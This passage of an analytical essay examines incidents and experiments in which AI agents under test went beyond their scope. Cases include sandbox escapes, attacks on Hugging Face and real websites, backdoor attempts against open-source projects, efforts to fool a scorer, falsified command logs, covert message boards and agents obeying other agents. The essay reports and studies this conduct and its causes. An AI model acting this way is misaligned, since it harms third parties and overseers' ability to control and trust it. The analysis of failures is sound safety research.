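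The option to give up may matter most in practice. When Anthropic offered the research model this option soon after the target had shut down, it abandoned its task every time. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times in the original run. Neither model was determined to attack outsiders from the start. Still, the broken quit command does not fully excuse Opus 4.6, because a model that cannot end its task can report the problem and do nothing more.

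### Anthropic's verdict on its own model

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" because, in its view, the models were following their instructions under a false belief that was "arguably" reasonable. It also noted that Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out.

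Facts in the same report weaken this judgement. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed about its environment. If that is right, the false belief does not fully excuse the model. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on. The open connection let the models reach the internet, but it does not explain why they attacked what they found there.

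Anthropic was also judging its own product, Claude, which it sells partly on good behaviour. Customers will find a badly configured test network less worrying than a reckless model. The July report ended on "cautious optimism", partly because the newest of the three models had stopped. Anthropic warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had faced different exercises, and the encouraging result came from a single run.

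To its credit, Anthropic kept investigating and published conclusions that were worse for it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic called the incidents serious and the models' actions misaligned, and released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. It maintained that the models had pursued only the task they were given, had not tried to hide anything, and would be unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. It also reported that newer models did much better in simulated versions of the exercises. These reassuring claims, like the July verdict, come from an interested party and need outside confirmation more than the admissions do.

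The September judgement fits the evidence better. Anthropic did not intend any of its models to attack outsiders, and Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 could have held back, since both did in the replays when someone made the limits plain. Both cases were therefore alignment failures, even though a closed network would have prevented all the damage. The July report was wrong to treat the two kinds of failure as alternatives, much the same mistake Amazon made with "not AI".

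A test by the UK's AI Security Institute also counts against the July verdict. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so no misconfiguration was involved. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's project and continued in follow-up tests even when told that the target was a real person who was not part of the exercise. This result is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement kept the model from its original plan.

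### A choice made in training

The model's share of the blame also traces back to people, but to those who trained it rather than those who set up the exercise. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on early versions of tasks that it could not legitimately complete, which rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, so it left them out of the other version's training, which also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the range that Anthropic had seen before, and the company chose it as Mythos 5.

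Anthropic now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably made the model worse. To test this, it trained another version from the same midpoint with more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. This is decent evidence that the training helps, but it does not show that the training would have prevented the PyPI attack.

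Anthropic also found training tasks in which Mythos 5 justified reckless acts, such as paying with a colleague's credit card, on the grounds that the website was only a mock-up. The website was a mock-up, so no harm resulted. These cases made up about 0.025 percent of training episodes and became rarer as training went on, which suggests that training was not steadily rewarding them. Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

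### Irregular's explanation

At a conference in London on 3 November 2026, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the incidents on human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg. He said that his company had not set up the isolation as intended, and that the test's configuration was at fault rather than models subverting safeguards.

Bloomberg reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had disclosed hacking incidents within the previous six months in tests that Irregular oversaw. Kumari names Meta's Muse Spark among the models in similar incidents. Bloomberg does not describe what Meta's or Google's models did, or what their prompts told them, so these cases cannot be compared closely with Claude's. They do strengthen the case that the set-up was at fault, because when models from several developers reach the internet from one company's tests, the obvious common factor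 is that company's configuration.

Lahav's explanation is believable because it embarrasses Irregular, but it also suits his clients, the AI companies, by drawing attention away from their models. It covers only part of what happened. The Claude models did not have to subvert any safeguard to reach the internet, but a configuration error cannot explain why Opus 4.7 deleted a real user's account after recognising the site as real.

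Lahav also said that the fix was "actually very straightforward" and that his company had made it on the day everything happened, presumably meaning the day of the discovery. The early Opus 4.6 left its exercise in January by the same route that the research model took months later, so neither Irregular nor Anthropic had closed that route in between. If the fix was that simple, it is harder to excuse how long the error went unnoticed. Lahav has published few technical details, and Bloomberg does not report whose deadlines caused the time pressure.

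Readers also can't tell from the published figures how often a model behaves this way when the internet is open. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them, and it has not published how many actually had an open connection. If only a few dozen did, the rate among them would be alarming.

Anthropic shares responsibility for the set-up because it wrote the false statement into its prompts and did not check the network. It now asks its partners to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the challenge can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim turns out to be false, the model has evidence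 that the prompt was wrong but no instruction to stay offline, and it may treat everything else it finds as unreliable. An instruction still applies when somebody has left the connection open, although it cannot replace a closed network.

### The outside review

Anthropic has hired METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week agreement that the two can extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information.

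METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Two of its other reports on Anthropic are easy to confuse with this investigation. On 20 October, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, and on 5 November it published a study of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the November study as separate from the work on the hacking incidents.

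METR had already set out what such an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether its training explains the behaviour. It also wants them to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. With that access, METR could repeat Anthropic's replays with its own graders and examine the January incident, which Anthropic has studied only briefly. For now, outsiders can check the Mythos 5 transcript themselves, but they depend on Anthropic's account of the other three incidents.

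## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models in sandboxes with no direct internet access. Hundreds of agents got around this barrier and broke into Hugging Face. In Irregular's exercises, by contrast, Claude reached the internet because the connection had been left open. A careless setting explains less here than in the earlier accidents, although OpenAI's staff also made mistakes.

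### A barrier with one opening

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that its products use to block hacking, as Anthropic did for Claude's exercises. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

The agents had to install ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach a package server on its research network that could fetch packages from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the server to send their own requests outside the network. The agents also found they could leave one another notes on the server. The table gives the main dates from the report.

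| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | A team noticed the notes and the forbidden access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | Received an alert, investigated and let the test continue |
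| 4–6 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they had found |
| 7–8 July | Found another way out and started a new message board | Restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Used credentials found online to break into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | Received an alert, traced the attack to their own agents and disclosed it |

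OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share used the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part, some perhaps only briefly.

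The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. OpenAI did not end the attack. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

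About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, but these agents ran without its usual safeguards.

### Why they attacked

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer they expected to check their work operated. Within hours of starting the board, the agents could calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way, so they spent most of their effort on fooling it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the attack an elaborate cover-up. Earlier accounts, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*,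 said instead that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test.

The earlier explanation was partly right. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or transcripts were for about 30 percent. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely.

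OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, they attacked another company to get around a check that did not exist. Like Mythos 5, they acted on a false belief, in their case about how the test was scored. That belief explains why they wanted information from Hugging Face, but it does not excuse breaking in.

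Some agents also practised falsifying the record of their own commands. Wijk and colleagues found clear cases, all of them small trials, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both can be true if the monitors use different logs from the ones the researchers received, but neither report explains this. The agents' written reasoning was almost always about deceiving the scorer and rarely about people, though those transcripts could also have misled a person who relied on them.

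### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, lists four patterns in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents.

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. It can arise in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI's summary describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by hitting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. That shortcut affected only the game, but an agent with tools and a network connection can take shortcuts that involve other people's computers.

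OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded this kind of conduct. One agent, told to recreate a program without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its interface had no such function, so it took control of the machine to change the time. During at least one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often.

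The scoring of the July test may also have encouraged cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined it, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. An agent that could not solve a task received the same failing mark whether it admitted failure or was caught cheating. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and cheating goes undetected with probability *p*. The expected score is then *p* for cheating and 0 for honesty, so any chance of success favours cheating. If being caught lost the agent *c* points, the expected score for cheating would be *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*. With a 20 percent chance of success, honesty would be the better choice if the penalty were more than a quarter of a point.

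Knox thinks this is probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. But a test does not normally train a model, so its marking scheme could have affected the agents only if earlier training had taught them to pursue scores, as OpenAI's findings suggest it had.

OpenAI wanted the second pattern, persistence. It had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems, and in the test it allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find and use the message board. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

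Some of those tasks were probably impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken by the intended route. OpenAI's models had failed to solve a smaller share than that, perhaps because they had obtained some correct flags by other routes. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, whereas an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to quit its exercise eight times.

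OpenAI deliberately trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and unauthorised communication also seems to have grown out of that skill. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

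On the board, agents then adopted one another's goals. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but noted that its task did not cover this and that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. This resembles prompt injection, except that no outside attacker planted the message. Other agents ran risky experiments for the group, giving up their own chance of passing.

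### What the agents wrote about it

The transcripts that OpenAI and the outside researchers published contradict the idea that the agents saw nothing wrong. A month earlier, in July, Fortune (2026) had written that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. He may be right that the agent did not aim to destroy anything.

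One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Another noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. A third acknowledged that the attack exceeded the intended scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task. Opus 4.7 had at least assumed that the company it attacked had agreed to take part.

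Some agents refused. One saw others gaining access to Hugging Face's machines, called it "clearly unethical" and did not join them. The board also rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system, because an agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). These refusals suggest the models could have acted otherwise, which makes the attack an alignment failure as well as a security failure. But refusals were rare, and no agent told a human. The researchers found at most six that considered doing so. Some of those thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one.

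The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for them to read themselves, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better than they were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and did so mainly to protect trade secrets. The researchers say they noted every omission that was important to their conclusions. They were not paid apart from free computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth.

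### What OpenAI's staff contributed

Switching off the hacking classifiers made sense in a test of hacking ability, but that does not explain the lack of other safeguards. OpenAI already used monitors to read its agents' written reasoning in much of its training and most of its internal coding work. It did not run them on these tests, although a monitor that only reads would not have lowered the scores.

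OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. OpenAI also reports that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the standard ChatGPT prompt and harness. The word "can" suggests that this is a best case, and OpenAI calls its similar experiments with Codex preliminary. Still, if the effect is close to that size, a few paragraphs of instructions might have prevented much of the harm.

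The package server was a latent condition. Many sandboxes shared it, often with the same credential, and it had the outside connection they lacked, so any agent that took over the server could use that connection. OpenAI did not know about the server's flaws, but it had chosen to make one complicated piece of software part of the barrier.

Staff also had warnings, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others. In late May a team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and investigators worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. They advised that the test could continue. When the server failed a week later, the people leading the response did not know about the message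 board or why it mattered. OpenAI therefore had the important facts before it restarted the tests, but they had not reached the people in charge.

The delay may also have worsened the model's behavior. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the first board and reach the internet through the server. If doing so sometimes helped agents complete their training tasks, training rewarded the model for it while no one acted on the warnings.

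The agents also left new weaknesses behind. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on another internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had stored on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. Other agents took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems that day. Axios reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials belonging to the tool that monitors for intruders.

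### What outsiders still cannot check

Forlini's main complaint is that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can use or change, and OpenAI did not answer when Forlini asked about this. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness and claimed that any other approach would fail. Many of the agents set out to evade this rule. It is not public whether the prompt also told them to stay off the internet or what to do if a task was impossible. Anthropic's replays suggest that such details can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

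Forlini also faults the technical report for leaving out code and examples of the agents' messages, though OpenAI's summary and the outside report do contain messages. The lack of information about training is a larger gap. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and it did not let the outside researchers study how the behaviour arose. The claim that training rewarded cheating therefore rests on OpenAI's word, though the company seems unlikely to have invented a claim that reflects badly on it.

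OpenAI's tone has also drawn criticism. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Describing how powerful the agents were can serve as advertising, which is a reason to trust OpenAI's admissions about its staff and training more than its remarks about a new era in hacking.

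### Whether "human error" still fits

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The technical report supports this, but also attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The attack on Hugging Face was new, but the behaviour that led to it had been occurring since May, with agents leaving notes and escaping to the internet in several training runs and tests.

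"Human error" describes the decision of 27 June quite well, because people who knew that agents were moving through the network let them continue. It describes what happened after 5 July less well. Staff took the server offline, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the flaw they had found. One such repair could have been enough at PocketOS or Amazon, but OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. They were actively looking for a way out and found another flaw, which neither OpenAI nor the server's developer knew about. Ordinary programs could have installed packages from that server for years without exposing it.

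One can reply that people designed the barrier and trained the model. They put a shared server with an outside connection within reach of agents built to find software weaknesses, gave the agents tasks that some could not solve, and rewarded similar conduct in training. They also repaired the server in July without changing the model that had broken into it. On this view, staff did err on 7 July by treating the first break-in only as a software fault when it was also evidence about the agents.

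That reply explains convincingly who was responsible, but it does not rule out the model as a cause, because the training decisions caused harm through the model's behavior. It also uses the word "error" too broadly. Someone could have stopped the test on 27 June, and the reason to do so was already known, but it is less clear what the trainers should have done differently. OpenAI writes that it patches most reward hacks but misses some, and that it often wants agents to find efficient shortcuts. A developer can be responsible for the results of such training even if no one made an identifiable mistake.

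Later events suggest that stronger barriers alone will not be enough. The complaint in California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that on 20 September, after the company had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested these claims.

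## Experiments that separate the model's part from the set-up's

The attack on Hugging Face combined a leaky barrier, some unsolvable tasks and models that training had rewarded for cheating, so nobody can work out from that one attack how much each contributed. In an experiment, researchers can change one factor and keep the others fixed. They can give several models the same task, tools and instructions, so that differences in conduct come from the models, or give one model different permissions or instructions to see the effect of the set-up. Both kinds of experiment need many runs, because a model may act differently each time it gets the same prompt.

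### Emulated tools in 2023

At first, a tester who wanted to know whether an agent would misuse a bank account had to build a fake bank. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues avoided this in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023) by introducing ToolEmu, a system in which GPT-4 simulated the tools. When the agent sent a tool call, GPT-4 wrote a plausible result, such as a confirmation of a transfer, and no money moved.

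Ruan and colleagues described 36 sets of tools in this way and put together 144 test cases. In each case, the user meant no harm but left out something that a careful agent would have checked before acting. Another model graded the transcripts. Even the safest agent, GPT-4 with safety requirements added to its prompt, failed in 23.9 percent of cases. GPT-4 failed more often without those requirements, so ToolEmu already included both kinds of comparison.

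ToolEmu's failure rate is a rough estimate, since human reviewers found that 68.8 percent of the failures it flagged could really happen. The models it tested date from 2023 and are long out of date. Emulated tools also have no real permissions, so ToolEmu could measure what a model did but not whether a narrower credential would have stopped it.

### 122 runs with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, made its most informative comparison by accident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing a new cyber range, a simulated company network for hacking tests, against an older one. It ran capture-the-flag exercises 122 times on the two ranges with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' hacking classifiers, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their own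 tests.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. In the worst case, which Kumari described, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent kept trying for 34 hours, on the mistaken assumption that the project would give it a way into the exercise. It invented a second person to vouch for its code. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

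AISI gives the number of runs for the two models that went out of bounds. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 percent of its runs and Sol in 3 percent. If both models were equally likely to go out of bounds in every run, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in 50.

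The calculation is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it sounds, because it assumes that the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. The Hacker News (the security news site, not the programmers' forum) adds that AISI does not present the split as a comparison or establish that the two models worked under matching conditions.

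In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task without leaving the intended scope. If Mythos 5 got more of those prompts than Sol did, AISI's mistake explains part of the gap between them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs agents left the intended scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

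AISI also lists its own omissions. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions. It also did not monitor the exercise in real time. Its general security monitoring detected the traffic on 28 July, and staff shut everything down within an hour.

According to OpenAI's more detailed description, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. Anthropic's replays indicate that a list of permitted targets would probably help, but AISI's agents had something close to such a list, and some of them still went after people who weren't on it.

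Access alone did not produce the harm. Mythos 5 stayed in bounds in 34 of its 43 runs, and five models never went out of bounds. But the same agent on a closed network could not have contacted the maintainer. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### The same kind of attack in a simulation

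AISI needed matching conditions and targets that could not be harmed for a fair comparison. According to its website, it reported on such a study on 28 September 2026. The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, along with two older OpenAI models, in an environment that simulated the internet and everyone on it, with the hacking classifiers again turned off.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often three models completed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the test. Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 in none.

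These rates do not apply to ordinary work. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the researchers gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack. Such a run starts when the permitted routes seem to have failed, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents suggest that this is when agents are most likely to try routes that aren't permitted.

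The simulated environment was the same for all three models, but its automated reply to requests for permission affected only Astra. Astra often asked before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person reading the request might well have refused. Asking is the better habit, but it does little good when the harness answers every question with "use your best judgement", so some of Astra's 29.2 percent may be due to the harness. Astra is still at fault for treating an answer it believed to be automatic as consent to attack strangers.

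### Shares that add up to more than 100 percent

From these figures we can calculate the fraction of the harm that each change would have prevented. Suppose a company ran the same agents on the real internet, and they succeeded as often as they did in the simulation. If *p* is the rate of harm without a change and *q* is the rate with it, the change prevents (*p* − *q*) / *p* of the harm.

In 1,000 runs, Astra would complete about 292 attacks. If the company removed all access to outside targets, and if no access means no harm, *q* is zero and the change prevents all 292. If the company kept the access but replaced Astra with Sol, it would have about 63 attacks, so the change prevents 229 of them:

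(29.2 − 6.3) / 29.2 = 0.78, or about 78 percent.

The two shares add up to 178 percent because about 229 of the attacks needed both Astra and the access. Either change would have prevented those attacks, so the sum counts them twice. Anyone who concludes that the model accounts for none of the harm because access accounts for all of it is assuming, as Amazon and at first Anthropic did, that shares of causation can't total more than 100 percent.

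The model's share also depends on which model replaces Astra. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, so using it instead would have prevented 100 percent of Astra's attacks, and the shares would add up to 200 percent.

People who need shares that add up to 100 percent, perhaps to split a bill, can get them by averaging. The calculation starts with Sol and no access, then adds access and Astra one at a time, in both orders. If access comes first, it adds 6.3 percentage points, and Astra then adds 22.9. If Astra comes first, it adds nothing, and access then adds all 29.2. The averages are about 17.8 points for access and 11.5 for Astra, or 61 and 39 percent of the total. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is fair in the sense that neither cause gains from coming first. But the percentages of blame depend on the chosen comparison as much as on the accident. If the calculation starts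 from GPT-5.5 instead of Sol, the split becomes 50 to 50, although Astra and its access are the same.

The assumption that no access means no harm is reasonable when an agent really has no access. AISI's simulation had no internet connection, and Astra's attacks there hurt nobody. The assumption is much less safe when people only believe the agent has no access, as in Irregular's exercises and OpenAI's sandboxes. A company that decides to cut an agent off may therefore prevent less than the assumed 100 percent of harm.

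The 78 percent is also uncertain because the samples may have been small. All three rates are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14, 3 and 0 attacks. If those were the samples, the 95 percent confidence interval around 78 percent would run from about 30 to about 93 percent. Astra would still come out worse than Sol, but perhaps not by much.

### Less skill or more restraint

A model completes an attack only if it is both willing to attack and able to succeed, so Sol's lower rate of completed attacks (6.3 percent of runs, against Astra's 29.2 percent) could come from less willingness or less skill. To illustrate with invented attempt and success rates, suppose Astra tries in 40 percent of runs and succeeds in 73 percent of its attempts. Sol could reach its 6.3 percent by trying just as often but succeeding in only about 16 percent of its attempts. It would then be as reckless as Astra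 but worse at hacking, and its rate would rise with its skill. Sol could also reach 6.3 percent by trying in only 9 percent of runs and succeeding in 70 percent of its attempts, which would mean it is more restrained than Astra.

Some of the evidence suggests that the models differ in willingness. AISI says that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate than the other two, including steps such as creating fake identities, which count even if the attack later fails. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a weaker model may give up on a plan before reaching any of these steps.

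OpenAI's own results favour Astra over Sol. In a test quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also claims in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that in realistic browsing and office settings Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to cause data loss, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. If the formula uses the 48 percent figure, replacing Astra with Sol would create harm instead of preventing most of it.

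OpenAI published these figures while launching Astra, so it had a reason to present Astra as the better-behaved model. Socket has a reason to stress the danger because it sells protection against malicious packages. But OpenAI's and AISI's findings can both be true. OpenAI's test seems to measure whether a model respects a stated target, while AISI's measures what the model does after other routes have failed, so a model could improve on OpenAI's test and get worse on AISI's.

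AISI also counts how often models try to cheat, a measure that depends less on skill. It defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. In results from 21 July, reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its hacking evaluations. OpenAI's Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5, in 7.8 percent. A week later, in the runs on the open internet, Sol did much better than a different Claude model, so rankings of this kind don't reliably carry over from one test to another.

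A cleaner test would use harmful acts that need no skill, such as the PocketOS agent's single web request. If researchers put several models in that position and counted the deletions, incompetence could not explain a low count. The test would also be closer to the accidents that ordinary companies have, since few of them ask an agent to break into anything.

### One model under different instructions

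AISI also tested Astra with instructions rewritten to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. "Occasionally" presumably means less often than 29.2 percent. If so, the clearer wording prevented some of the attacks, but without a rate we can't tell how many. Punto Informatico reports that Astra sometimes went ahead even though the instructions indicated that there was no internet connection, and justified the attack by saying that it was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it.

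The three Claude models in Anthropic's replays differed in what would stop them, which is consistent with instructions being useful but unreliable. Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere found something similar in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In their tests, models controlled a fictional company's email, faced replacement, and knew a compromising secret about the executive in charge. Many tried blackmail. An explicit instruction against such behaviour made it much rarer but did not end it.

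In all of these experiments, the model may guess that it is being tested, which AISI names as the main limitation of its Astra study. It isn't clear which way this distorts the results. A model that suspects a test may behave better because someone is watching. In the study by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, against 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. But believing that its surroundings were simulated made Mythos 5 more willing to attack. AISI's rate is too low if Astra reasoned like Opus 4 and too high if it reasoned like Mythos 5.

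The July runs do not settle this either, although they used the real internet. AISI's technical report, as Willison quotes it, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. This made no difference to the people affected, but it matters to a developer who wants to repair the model, because a model that misjudges whether its targets are real needs a different repair from one that knows they are real and continues.

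### An impossible task and a real website

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a small research company, tested one model on the same kind of task while changing its access from round to round. The company wanted to know what agents would do with a task that has no solution, so it asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. It also told the agents repeatedly never to stop or give up.

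TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian account of the episode, reports that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards on. The identification comes from Trajectory Labs, and Epoch AI said it had not independently verified which models were involved. If the identification is right, the case answers a common objection to AISI's figures, that the models misbehaved only because the testers had switched off their protections.

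Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff. It says the agents accessed no private data. The table follows the sequence in TecnoAndroid.

| Round | What the agents were meant to reach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | The live website | About 40 agents looked for administrators' passwords and private test records |
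| From 21 October | A local copy of the site | By 23 October some had recognised the copy and reached the real site |
| Next | The copy, with the real site's known addresses blocked | One agent reached the real site at another address |
| Next | The copy, with direct connections to the real site blocked | One agent still obtained public pages from it |
| From 26 October | The live site, this time with Epoch's agreement | More than 65,000 requests to a decoy, and more impersonation |
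| Isolated runs | No network at all | Agents switched off a mock network control in all three complete runs |

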